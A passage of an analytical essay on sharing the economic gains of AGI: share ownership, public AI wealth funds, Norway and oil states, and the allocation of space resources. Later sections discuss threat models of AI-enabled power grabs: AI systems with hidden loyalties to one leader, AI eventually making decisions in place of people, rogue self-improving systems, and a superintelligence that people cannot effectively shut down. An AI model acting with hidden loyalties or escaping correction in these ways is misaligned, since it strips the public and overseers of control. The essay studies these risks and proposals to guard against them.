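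An international project like CERN, the European physics laboratory, would include more countries. But it would need a lot of public money, and Bostrom doubts that it could keep secrets with staff from all over the world. His model is closer to Intelsat, a consortium of governments that built a global satellite network, in which countries' votes depended on how much they invested in the system and used it. Bostrom thinks a treaty like Intelsat's would take too long if AGI is near, whereas company law already exists and investors trust it. He grants that other countries might find an Intelsat for AGI more legitimate, and that it could spare them from paying American taxes on their profits.

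### Ten times nothing

People without savings can't buy shares, so they would gain nothing. If AGI Corp's value rises tenfold, someone with $100,000 invested gains $900,000, while someone with $100 invested gains $900. Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence per person, but compares this with what realistic alternatives would give them. He calculates a Gini coefficient of 0.96 for a national project in which all Americans have equal stakes and nobody else has any. For worldwide stock ownership he estimates 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly more equal.

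That comparison doesn't show who wins and who loses. In the earlier world of 100 people, where AI adds 900 units, a national project would give each of the host country's four citizens 225. If the gains instead follow wealth, as in Bostrom's model, the richest person receives a little under 450, because the richest 1 percent own almost half of everything, and most of the rest goes to other people with substantial savings. Compared with a national project, Bostrom's model leaves a German with a good pension better off and a poor American much worse off, while someone in Malawi with no savings gets nothing directly from either.

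Shares in AI companies are probably also less evenly spread than shares in general, since founders and early investors hold so many. Later buyers pay a price that reflects expected gains. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly In Talks With UAE Funds For $30B Funding*, OpenAI was seeking new money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, after selling shares in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Whoever buys at $1.4 trillion profits only from growth beyond that. The shares can still be useful as insurance against losing work to machines, because they should rise if machines take over people's jobs, but only people with money to spare can buy them.

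Bostrom suggests that governments, charities and religious organizations could buy shares in AI companies for the poor. Governments would also tax some of the profits, and competition between several companies could pass some of the gains on to customers as lower prices. Wealthy states already invest in AI companies. Funds from the United Arab Emirates, for example, have discussed putting as much as $10 billion into OpenAI's new round, which would buy about 0.7 percent of the company. The governments of the poorest countries have many uses for $10 billion that are more urgent.

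The model also depends on the host government keeping its promise even when it would gain most from breaking it. Bostrom points out that AGI companies may be easier political targets than defence contractors, because they will employ few people for their size and voters may blame them for job losses. He hopes that rich and powerful shareholders will defend the companies. They may well do so, but they would also have a reason to oppose heavier taxes that would benefit everyone else. A government that has promised not to confiscate the companies' gains may later find it hard to share them more widely.

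### Public funds in 2026

Public ownership would reach people who can't afford shares. In April 2026 OpenAI published a set of policy ideas, which it introduced in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). One was a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The Decoder reported that the fund would own a mix of AI companies and other businesses and pay the returns directly to citizens. The document didn't settle where the money would come from, and according to Futurism, OpenAI wanted policymakers and AI companies to work that out together. OpenAI called the ideas "early and exploratory". By June it had received more than 400 responses and was choosing researchers to fund.

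Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, reported in July that Sam Altman had floated the idea that leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their shares to American public funds. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, OpenAI's 5 percent would be worth $70 billion, or about $200 per American. If the fund paid out 5 percent of its value a year, each person would get about $10 a year.

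Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent from Vermont, introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) puts the threshold for the tax at $200 million in annual sales. Companies that also do other business would have to separate their AI operations, so that the public's half stake covered only those operations.

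Senator Bernie Sanders's office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the shares would be worth about $7 trillion, and that paying out 5 percent a year would give every American more than $1,000. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and try to block decisions that hurt the public. The president would choose the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

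Donald Trump has been enthusiastic but vague. In 2025 he ordered officials to plan a national wealth fund, and in June 2026 he talked about AI companies "giving back something to the public" (Prospect, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). When an interviewer asked him about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

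By early December, Trump was considering a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia but had not raised it with the company, according to Reuters' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, objected that Nvidia doesn't need government help, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026). The government got shares in another chipmaker, Intel, by converting grants it had promised the company, but it has given Nvidia no comparable grants to trade.

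The Trump administration already owns a lot of stock. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals since the start of Trump's second term, worth about $30 billion. One analyst quoted in the article complains that Washington has many dealmakers but "no chief investment officer". A government can own shares without running a fund for citizens or entitling anyone to a dividend.

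Canada has gone further towards an actual fund. The government is putting C$25 billion into the new Canada Strong Fund, which may buy shares in Canadian AI companies, according to Bloomberg's *Canada’s Sovereign Wealth Fund to Start Its Retail Offering in 2027*. Savers will be able to buy notes that repay at least what they put in and pay more if the fund does well. The government has also agreed to invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, a Toronto AI developer. The responsible minister, quoted in BetaKit's *Cohere deal won’t be last time feds take stake*, says the investment gives Canadians "a seat at the table". People without savings will miss out on the notes, as they would on Bostrom's shares.

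| Scheme | Where the assets come from | Who receives the returns | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | left open | citizens directly | reviewing ideas and grants, June 2026 |
| Altman's 5 percent | gifts of shares | public funds | floated, July 2026 |
| Sanders's bill | one-time levy of 50 percent, paid in shares | citizens and public services | introduced June 2026; Roll Call thought the Republican Congress unlikely to pass it |
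| Trump's stakes | purchases, converted grants and other deals | the government | more than 40 deals; an Nvidia stake under discussion, December 2026 |
| Canada Strong Fund | public money and savers' notes | the government and holders of the notes | notes planned for early 2027 |

### Norway's fund

Supporters of these schemes usually point to Norway. Its government set up a fund in 1990 to invest the country's oil revenue, and Prospect puts the fund's value at well over $2 trillion, more than $390,000 per citizen. Norway aims to spend only about 3 percent of it a year, which comes to nearly $12,000 per citizen. Unlike Alaska's dividend, this money goes into the national budget to help pay for public services.

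Norway had some advantages that the United States lacks. The oil lay under waters Norway controlled, so companies had to accept heavy taxes to get it. The Norwegian state saved the revenue over decades, while the American government runs a deficit and would have to borrow to buy shares. It would lose money if the shares returned less than the interest on the debt. A levy paid in shares avoids the borrowing but takes property that people already own, whereas Norway mostly charged companies for access to a public resource. Sanders replies that AI companies built their products from humanity's collective knowledge, which is the argument from the tree of knowledge again.

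Norway's fund also invests only abroad, in thousands of companies, so it depends little on any one of them, and the government doesn't have to regulate the businesses it owns through the fund. Canada's fund may invest only in Canada, and Sanders's would own half of the companies that Washington has to regulate.

### Are the shares worth having?

AI companies may be worth far less than their share prices suggest. Prospect describes how Nvidia agreed to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which committed to spend the money on Nvidia's chips, and asks how much of the boom is companies passing money back and forth. The government's stake in Intel, which cost $8.9 billion, rose in value to $61 billion and then fell to about $41 billion within weeks.

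Overvaluation matters less if the public gets the shares for free. If a government buys shares for $100 billion and they turn out to be worth $20 billion, taxpayers lose $80 billion, but if companies hand over the same shares, the public still gains $20 billion. So overvaluation is a strong objection to buying AI shares with borrowed money and a weak one to Sanders's levy, though it is a reason not to count on a $1,000 dividend. Many AI companies reinvest whatever they earn, so the commission might have to sell shares to pay the dividend. If it sold 5 percent of its shares each year and prices didn't rise, half the fund would be gone in about 14 years.

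The dividend is also small compared with what people could lose. American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024. Sanders's fund would pay out $350 billion a year, or 3 percent of that. If AI wiped out half of all wages, a fund paying 5 percent a year would need $120 trillion in assets to replace the lost wages.

The fund might grow a great deal in that case, because the companies that replaced the workers would be more profitable. If the lost $6 trillion became profit for companies half owned by the public, the public's share would be $3 trillion a year. But the profits might go to companies that use AI rather than those that build it, or to the owners of land and power stations. This is a good reason for the fund to own a bit of everything, as OpenAI suggests, though the public would then own less of any AI company that did extremely well.

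A levy can also discourage investment, because even if governments promise to impose it only once, investors may expect another. In the earlier example, the investors who needed $50 billion from a successful project would need $100 billion if they expected to give up half their shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* objects that a threshold of $200 million in sales would also apply to many companies well below the top of the industry. A company with sales of $190 million would have a strong reason to stay below the threshold.

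### A regulator that owns the company

Senator Angus King of Maine asks whether a government would pass a rule that hurt the profits of a company it partly owned, which he calls a "built-in conflict of interest" (Chalfant 2026, *Debatable*). If a safety rule lowered the value of AI companies by $1 trillion, a fund that owned 5 percent of their shares would lose $50 billion, and one that owned half would lose $500 billion. Citizens would see the loss in their dividends but would not hear about the accidents the rule prevented.

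Norway shows that the worry is realistic, since it still issues licences to drill for oil and gas in the Arctic despite having done a lot for the environment at home. Prospect suggests that Altman may see 5 percent as a cheap way to buy protection from regulation. The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* argues that a 5 percent stake is either based on hype or far too small to pay for the damage AI would do.

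Public ownership could also let the public slow AI down, as Sanders wants. A commission with half of the votes could do that from inside the company, without waiting for Congress to pass a law. Whether the commission did so would depend on its members, who would have to choose between a larger dividend, which voters would notice first, and a safer product.

The commission would be very powerful, because any four of its seven members could decide how to cast half of the votes in every large AI company in the country. The bipartisan list and the Senate's approval would make it harder for a president to fill the commission with loyalists, but a president whose party dominated Congress might manage it. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, dislikes "big government owning Big Tech", though he is somewhat more favourable to a wealth fund.

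Even a small stake can distort a government's decisions. Tim Kaine, a Democratic senator from Virginia, reports that companies already fear losing defence contracts to competitors that the government partly owns. His Republican colleague Mike Rounds worries that the government would stay loyal to a company after a better one came along. Buying a little of every company reduces both problems. A fund could also hold shares without votes, which would keep politicians out of the boardroom but leave the public with no say over the companies. That is a lot to give up, given how much power these companies may have. A better arrangement might be for the fund to vote only on a few matters fixed by law, such as mergers and safety commitments, while a separate agency writes the regulations.

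### People outside the host country

Nearly all these funds would pay only citizens. OpenAI's document says solutions "must ultimately be global", according to The Decoder, but its fund is national. If Sanders's fund split its $350 billion among everyone in the world, each person would get about $43 a year instead of the $1,000 Americans would receive. American politicians are unlikely to campaign for that, so the other 96 percent of humanity would have to rely on corporate promises, on what their own governments can buy or tax, or on agreements between states.

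*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Claire Dennis and colleagues, 2025) considers three forms such agreements could take: sharing the resources needed for AI, such as computing power and data; giving more people access to finished AI systems; and transferring part of the money AI earns. Countries might do this to reduce poverty, to help poorer countries make their own technological choices, or to win partners for agreements on how to govern AI.

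What a country receives affects how independent it becomes. A hospital in Malawi could start using a free medical AI immediately, but the American company that runs it could cut off access at any time. A data center inside Malawi would be harder to take away, though it needs reliable electricity and trained staff, and the government could use it to spy on its citizens. Money is the most flexible but also the easiest for a corrupt official to steal. For a poor country, cheap access now and a growing claim on profits later would probably be worth more than a data center that is out of date in five years.

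The cost to the host country could be small. In the world of 100 people, suppose the four people in the host country gave away 1 percent of the 900 units they gained. Each would still gain about 223 units, and the other 96 people, who have an income of 1 each, would become 9 percent richer. Giving away 10 percent would nearly double their incomes. The rich world's record is discouraging, though, since most rich countries have failed for decades to meet the United Nations target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in aid.

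Self-interest may be a better motive for sharing the gains than generosity. A host country that wants others to stop racing, inspect data centers or restrict dangerous systems could offer them a share of the profits to do so. Bostrom's model relies partly on the same idea, since a government that owns part of AGI Corp has less reason to sabotage it. But what countries received would then depend on their bargaining power. China could ask for a lot, and so could the Netherlands, which makes machines that the leading chip factories depend on. Malawi has little to offer and could easily end up with nothing, even though its people are among those who need the money most.

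A fixed formula would serve Malawi better because the money would not depend on what each country could threaten or withhold. Under an agreement modelled on the Windfall Clause, host countries could promise a rising percentage of AI profits to a fund for everyone, divided by population or need. But someone would still have to make the host countries pay, and the promise would be most valuable to Malawi in a future where those countries had become too strong for anyone to force them.

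## Whether transfers last when people's work no longer gives them power

Promises that nobody can enforce are also a problem inside rich countries. One government can give every citizen a dividend, and a later one can cancel it. Today people who object can strike, refuse to pay taxes or vote the government out, and soldiers may refuse to stop them. Superintelligence could remove most of these checks on the government.

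The argument that transfers would then be fragile has four steps:

1. Rulers and owners have shared wealth and votes partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. Superintelligent machines could do the work, earn the taxable income and do the fighting, so rulers and owners would no longer need people.
3. People would then depend on the goodwill of whoever controls the machines.
4. Goodwill can fail, and people without power couldn't restore it.

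The last step matters because the payments have to continue for so long. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that the people in charge stop caring about everyone else and stop paying. If the public can force them to resume payments, it loses a few years of income. Otherwise, the payments have a 37 percent chance of lasting a century, and if medicine let people live for 300 years, a newborn would have only a 5 percent chance of being paid for life.

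### Two versions of the argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also can't run without people, which the paper suggests may matter even more. For example, soldiers can refuse orders, so a government that mistreats its soldiers' families may lose its army. No society has ever been without this protection, so we hardly notice it.

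The protection that people get from their work can disappear without anyone plotting against them. Companies replace staff with AI to keep up with competitors, and governments replace officials to keep up with rival countries. Elections might continue while politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass and what existing laws mean.

Kulveit and colleagues also think that redistribution can make the political problem worse. A government that depends on taxing its citizens needs them to be productive and cooperative. If it instead taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens depend on the government, and it can threaten to stop paying them.

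Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). The title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies. Drago and Laine focus on powerful people's incentives. Governments build schools partly because educated workers produce more, and technology companies do their engineers' laundry because engineers can leave. Parents may still want human teachers after AGI, but the government would have less reason to pay for them.

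Drago and Laine also worry that a country that taxes AI companies to fund a UBI could fall behind its rivals. Suppose two countries' economies would each double every year if they reinvested everything they could, but one gives its citizens 5 percent of what it could have reinvested. After ten years its economy is 22 percent smaller than its rival's, and after 50 years it is 72 percent smaller. A country that can defend itself with a smaller economy could accept this, but other countries may find even small transfers hard to keep up.

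The two versions differ over who ends up with power. Drago and Laine expect some people to stay in charge of the machines, at least for a while, and to neglect everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues think the AI systems may end up making the decisions, in which case even a billionaire could lose control. Drago and Laine want to spread AI widely so that ordinary people stay useful for longer. Kulveit and colleagues propose better democratic procedures and limits on what AI may own or decide, but they regard such limits mostly as stopgaps and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

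*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. A long interruption would give people time to organize while employers and governments still needed them.

### Why elites extended the vote

History supports the first step, though not quite in the way the argument requires. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that European elites gave poorer men the vote in the nineteenth century mainly because they feared revolution. When the British prime minister Earl Grey introduced electoral reform in 1831, after years of riots, he said, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." The 1832 reform raised the electorate to 813,000 and left about 23 million people without a vote. After more riots, a second reform in 1867 increased the number of voters from 1.4 million to 2.5 million, and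 a third in 1884 doubled that number.

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the rich can't keep the poor calm just by paying them. The poor can threaten a revolution only from time to time, and they know the rich will stop paying once the danger passes.

Suppose a poor family has 3 units a year without help and 7 when the rich pay as much tax as the government can collect. A revolution would give the family only 5 a year from then on, because the fighting would destroy part of the wealth. If the family values next year's income at 90 percent of this year's, occasional payments prevent a revolution only if the threat returns in at least 44 percent of years. If it returns less often, the rich have to give the poor the vote. The poor can then set the tax themselves and get 7 every year.

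This means a population that can threaten revolution more often may be less likely to get the vote. Germany had the largest socialist party in Europe, and its rulers built a welfare state but didn't give up control until 1919. South Korea redistributed 50 percent of its farmland and Taiwan about 25 percent when their governments feared communism, but both became democracies only much later.

In Britain, inequality fell after the voting reforms. The Gini coefficient for England and Wales rose from 0.400 in 1823 to 0.627 in 1871, then fell to 0.443 by 1901. Taxes more than doubled as a share of national product between 1867 and 1927. But Acemoglu and Robinson say growth in the number of skilled workers also helped reduce inequality, so the reforms don't explain the whole fall.

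People whose work has lost all economic value can't gain anything by threatening to strike, but they could still revolt. Superintelligence could remove that threat too, if automated police could predict and stop any uprising. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, an elite that still holds power pays nothing if it faces no threat of revolution. Revolutions always succeed in the model, and nobody can take back the vote once people have it. People in today's democracies already have the vote, so for them the risk is that a ruler with a robot army could cancel elections or ignore the results.

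Changes in military technology have shifted power before. Drago and Laine cite research by MacInnes and colleagues on the ancient world. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small elite in chariots dominated the battlefield. Iron made it possible to arm much of the population, and power and wealth became less concentrated. Robot armies would be more like bronze weapons if only a few people could afford them or had permission to use them.

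Acemoglu and Robinson accept that fear of revolution wasn't the only reason elites extended the vote. The elite's values may have changed, rival politicians wanted new supporters, and the middle class pushed for reform. They think these explanations matter most for women's right to vote. Changed values could survive automation, so the more they mattered in the past, the weaker the case for expecting rulers to take the vote away.

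### What oil does to governments

Oil offers a partial test of the argument, because a government can live on oil money without taxing most of its people. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found a strong link between oil exports and authoritarian rule, including outside the Middle East. Ross found at least limited support for three explanations: oil governments buy off demands for democracy with low taxes and favours, they can afford more police and soldiers, and growth based on oil doesn't change society in the ways that usually lead to democracy.

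Haber and Menaldo challenged this finding in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Countries with oil may differ from other countries in many ways unrelated to oil, such as their history, so Haber and Menaldo collected data going back to 1800 and compared each country with itself over time. They found no sign that oil or other resources made countries less democratic.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Most of the years in the data provide little evidence about the effects of oil, because few countries produced much of it. No country produced more than $100 worth per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, those without oil became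 democracies more than twice as often as those with it, or five times as often if only countries producing at least $500 of oil per person count as having oil.

Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who received the oil money. Until the late 1960s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. In the 1970s, governments took over the oil fields or negotiated much better terms, and the money started going to rulers.

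This raises a concern about public AI wealth funds, which would also move profits from companies to the government. The evidence suggests that the public should worry about who can stop the payments as well as how large they are. A fund that has to pay citizens directly, under rules that no single government can change, would be safer than one that pays into the national budget. The evidence doesn't show that companies should keep the money, since a company with enough AI could become as powerful as a government.

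The oil studies mostly explain why dictatorships survive. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) is more relevant to countries that are already democratic. It compares 12 countries where oil wealth changed suddenly with a weighted mix of similar countries where it didn't. Oil usually made a country less democratic in the long run, but not if the country was already highly democratic. *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll) also finds that a huge oil discovery in Guyana hasn't transformed the country's politics in the way the theory predicts.

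Dictators with similar amounts of oil can treat their people very differently. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, according to the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote. From 1971 to 2010, the number of children who died young fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 in Oman, and from 263 to 109 per 1,000 in Equatorial Guinea.

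Eibl and Hertog think rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. This supports the fourth step, because Oman's ruler had a reason besides kindness to look after his people. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would still work against a government with advanced surveillance and armed drones.

### What Norway can and can't show

A government can receive a lot of money that its people didn't earn and still serve them well, if its institutions are good enough to begin with. Norway now gets about 30 percent of its government revenue from oil, and the Democratic Republic of Congo gets about a third of its revenue from mining. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, long before it found oil, with honest officials, working courts and a critical press. In Congo, nearly three-quarters of the people live on less than $2.15 a day.

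Norway's government gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil, and it needs Norwegians to run its hospitals, schools and army. Even dictators in oil states need guards who will obey them. No government has ever been able to run without people's work, so the record of oil states may make automation look safer than it is.

The comparison with oil states could also make automation look more dangerous than it is. A single army can guard a few oil fields, whereas AI income might come from thousands of companies in many places. On the other hand, Drago and Laine point out that AI won't run out. Governments of oil states know their oil won't last forever, which gives them a reason to educate their people for other work.

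### Why rich countries support people who can't work

Trammell and Ho think the argument may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country spends a lot on people whose labour has little market value, such as the old, the disabled and the very poor. Rich people pay for this partly because the law forces them to, and other rich people's taxes fund the courts that enforce the law. In effect, each of them pays because the others would punish him if he didn't. Such an arrangement could continue after machines did all the work.

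Many countries support people who have been severely disabled since birth and will never hold a job, even though no ruler needs their labour. They are a better example than pensioners of people who receive transfers without having power through their work. Pensions are weak evidence because retired people paid into the system while they worked, and current workers support pensions because they expect to grow old themselves.

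Still, most of the voters who demand that support work or have worked. They can strike, move abroad or stop paying taxes if the government ignores them. Today people without power get help from people who have it, but after full automation hardly anyone would have power to use on someone else's behalf. People in poor countries also need help, but most rich countries miss even the United Nations aid target. This may be because foreigners have no power over rich governments, or because voters care less about them.

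Trammell and Ho's arrangement also needs several rich people of roughly equal strength. If ten owners each hold a tenth of the machines and one stops paying, the other nine can probably force him to pay. In the earlier economy of 1,000 units, the richest person receives more than the other 99 combined. If machines can fight, the other owners may be unable to make that person pay anything.

Trammell and Ho admit that the same reasoning could support an arrangement with no government policy, in which robot owners cooperate only with other owners who give money to the public. They call this the philanthropic equilibrium and say that, as far as they know, nobody proposes relying on it. A shock or a new deal among the owners could end the arrangement.

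Their reply shows that the third step is too simple, because people can receive money through laws and habits even if the people in charge aren't kind. But the recipients could not defend those laws themselves, and would have to hope that the owners kept enforcing them against one another.

### Non-domination

Suppose a council controls all the robots in a country. Everyone is healthy and ten times as rich as before, and the council has never hurt anyone. But it could stop everyone's payments tomorrow, and nobody could prevent it.

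The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination. By that definition, the people in this country aren't free, because the council can interfere in their lives arbitrarily, even if it never does. They would probably hesitate to criticize the council, even if it had never punished a critic. Giving them a legal right to the payments wouldn't help if the council also commanded everyone who could enforce that right.

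Pettit argues that a government can use force without dominating people only if they share control over it equally. The minimum guarantee would therefore fail this test if it covered only food and medicine, or if people had a vote that the council could ignore.

Pettit's standard may be too demanding. A modern army could overthrow its government, but we don't usually say this makes everyone in the country unfree. A general would need thousands of people to go along with a coup, and some might refuse. With an army of obedient robots, a coup might need only one person. The number of people who would have to agree is therefore probably a more useful measure than whether anyone has the capacity to seize power at all.

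In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) considers a superintelligence with authority over a limited task, such as enforcing treaties. He assumes it tries to do its job and people have the legal right to shut it down. He applies six tests: legitimacy, accountability, whether people can correct the system, non-domination, limits on its scope, and whether society could cope if the system broke down. He finds the arrangement fails four of them in ways that better technology alone wouldn't fix.

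Two of the failures might have practical solutions. Independent reviewers could help keep the system within its limits, and several AI systems could check one another so that society wouldn't depend on just one. Rost thinks the other two, legitimacy and non-domination, need new political theory. Citizens can't judge reasons they don't understand, and a right to overrule the system means little if they can't use it.

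He compares this with a central bank. Legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's governor and appoint a new one. If one of these checks is weak, the others may still work. With a superintelligence, all the checks could fail together, because each depends on people being able to judge the system's performance.

Rost studies an AI that holds authority itself, whereas much of the worry about transfers concerns people who command AI. Those people would be no smarter than anyone else, so citizens with equally good AI advisers might be able to understand what they were doing, but could still lack the power to remove them.

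### Plans and promises

In *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill lists ways to prevent autocracy after AGI. He wants to keep democracies from becoming autocratic, make it harder for existing autocracies to entrench themselves, and stop them from dominating the world.

He is concerned about AI systems that are loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties that nobody can detect, and small groups that have the best AI to themselves. Governments could require AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and companies could limit what even their executives can do with it. An army could buy AI from several suppliers so that no company could turn all the army's weapons against the government. Citizens could have superintelligent advisers to help them protect their democracy, and people living under dictators could have communication tools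 that are hard to censor.

Because even a democracy might turn autocratic if it dominated the world, MacAskill suggests that several countries develop AGI together, or that America's allies take a larger role in making chips. He warns that some of the measures he discusses, such as speeding up AI development in democracies, could make an arms race worse. Speeding up development would also leave less time to put the other protections in place.

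In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its AI model Claude to behave. The constitution notes that people who seized power illegitimately in the past needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials, and that AI could remove this check. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that such a seizure requires, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic asks.

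If this worked, a robot soldier might refuse an order to fire on a crowd, as a human soldier might. This is one of the few company commitments that address the power problem directly. But it depends on the training working, and Anthropic can rewrite the constitution, which also doesn't fully cover some of the company's specialized models. A government that wanted an obedient army could also use another company's AI.

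Outsiders cannot enforce the promises about concentrated power and democratic decisions that OpenAI made in its Charter and its five principles of April 2026. OpenAI dropped its profit cap even though attorneys general had some power to object, so these promises deserve less trust than the cap did.

### If everyone has powerful AI

Giving everyone powerful AI would make it harder for a few people to take control, but it would also help people who want to start a pandemic or shut down a power grid. Suppose a million people have a system that could help them cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying each year. If a tenth of attempts succeed, the chance of a catastrophe is about 10 percent a year. If only one person had the system, the chance would be close to zero, but that person might become a dictator.

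Drago and Laine want to improve defences so it is safe to spread AI widely. They suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA, testing wastewater for new diseases, and using AI to rewrite insecure software. If these measures cut the success rate of attacks from one in ten to one in a thousand, the yearly chance of a catastrophe in the example would fall to about 0.1 percent. They also think control of AI will become concentrated anyway without good defences, because frightened voters would let the government take control after a disaster.

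It isn't clear that defences can keep up. A new system might find a weakness before anyone knows what to defend against, and a single engineered pandemic could kill more people than any dictator has. Drago and Laine argue that spreading AI also protects against a rogue system, because the rest of the world would be better able to fight back. They admit this depends on how fast AI can improve itself. If a rogue system could quickly become far more capable than everything else, preventing anyone from creating one would be more important, and every additional developer would add to the risk.

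Their plan also needs time. They want people to use AI to stay productive for as long as possible, and to acquire a share of the AI economy before their work loses its value. In 2025 they thought people had at least a few years. Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen rapidly since then, which suggests that the time may be shorter than they hoped.

Once people's work no longer gives them power, they would depend on what they own. But ownership also relies on courts and police, and a ruler with a robot army could take people's shares as easily as he could stop their universal basic income. Widespread ownership would protect people mainly if it gave them some control over the machines, for example through rights to shut them down.

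It may be safer to spread control over powerful AI without giving everyone a copy. A dangerous system could run in a few secure places and act only with the agreement of several independent groups, such as a court, a legislature and a panel of randomly chosen citizens. Neither a terrorist nor a president could then use the system alone. But the groups would have to stay independent, because a president who could threaten or replace their members would soon control the system.

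## Dividing up space and other unclaimed resources

Almost everything beyond Earth is unowned, but almost everything on Earth that a superintelligent civilization could use already has an owner, so sharing it means taxing somebody or taking something from them.

About 1.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts of sunlight reach the top of the Earth's atmosphere, roughly 9,000 times the power humanity uses now. The Sun gives off two billion times as much, and nearly all of it escapes into space. A large enough fleet of machines built from asteroids or a small planet could orbit the Sun and collect it. Forethought warns that whoever takes the solar system's resources first could turn a temporary lead into a permanent one. If two countries' robot fleets both double every year and one country starts ten years earlier, it will have about 1,000 times as many robots as its rival and may claim everything useful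 first.

Spacecraft that build copies of themselves could in principle reach about 20 billion galaxies the size of the Milky Way, or 2.4 for each person alive. Aliens might get to most of them first. *Stratified Utopia*, an online essay about dividing the universe, cites a model by Robin Hanson and colleagues in which humanity meets expanding aliens after 200 million to 2 billion years and ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Even 100,000 galaxies would give every person more than a million stars.

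### Space law and the mining dispute

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from appropriating the Moon or any other celestial body by claiming sovereignty, occupying it or any other means. It also says that they should explore and use space for the benefit of all countries. O'Brien, in *Is outer space a de jure common-pool resource?*, notes that states have usually claimed new resources on a first-come, first-served basis, and still do in the Arctic as the ice melts. Because the treaty blocks this in space, space resembles a common-pool resource, such as a fishery, where nobody can shut others out but each user leaves less for everyone else.

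Governments disagree about whether a company can own the rock it mines on the Moon, since it can't own the Moon itself. Supporters of mining compare it to fishing, where people can own the fish they catch without owning the sea. According to The Space Review, a United Nations committee is still discussing the rules. Meanwhile, the United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed their own space mining laws. Signatories of the US-led Artemis Accords have also agreed that mining does not necessarily count as appropriation.

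The fishing comparison works for a few tonnes of moon dust, but superintelligent machines might take apart all of Mercury to build solar collectors. If a company owned whatever it extracted, it would then own the whole planet, and the ban on appropriation would achieve little.

Common Wealth's *Star Wars*, an essay in defence of common ownership, says that until recently lawyers read the Outer Space Treaty as banning all appropriation. The Moon Agreement of 1979 went further and declared the Moon the common heritage of mankind, which gives countries without space programmes a basis for demanding a share of the proceeds. The United States, Russia and China never joined it. Any country can leave the Outer Space Treaty on one year's notice, and a country with a long lead in space would be the most tempted to leave.

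Companies are already using up parts of space on a first-come basis. In November 2026 the European Southern Observatory protested after American regulators approved Starmind, SpaceX's plan to put another million satellites into low Earth orbit to run AI (Gough, 2026, *The ESO is Deeply Concerned About Space Data Centers*). SpaceX doesn't have to buy the orbits from anyone, and a decision by one country's regulator affects the night sky for astronomers everywhere.

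### Four rules for first ownership

The world's assets are worth about $500 trillion. If people exchanged all of them for the 20 billion reachable galaxies, each galaxy would cost $25,000. The table uses that price to compare three people: one who has $1 billion and launches the first probes, one with average wealth of about $60,000, and one with nothing.

| Rule | Billionaire with the first probes | Person with average wealth | Person with nothing |
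|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | up to 20 billion galaxies | 0 | 0 |
| Equal shares | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Shares by existing wealth | 40,000 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Common ownership with leases | an equal part of the rent | an equal part of the rent | an equal part of the rent |

Locke thought that you come to own something unowned by working on it, provided you leave enough, and as good, for others. It is hard to say how much property a given amount of work should earn. Nozick asked whether an astronaut who clears a patch of ground on Mars would own the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. If no work is required, making a claim takes almost no effort. For example, a reader of the essay *On Owning Galaxies* has claimed, half seriously, a galaxy about 2.2 billion light-years away.

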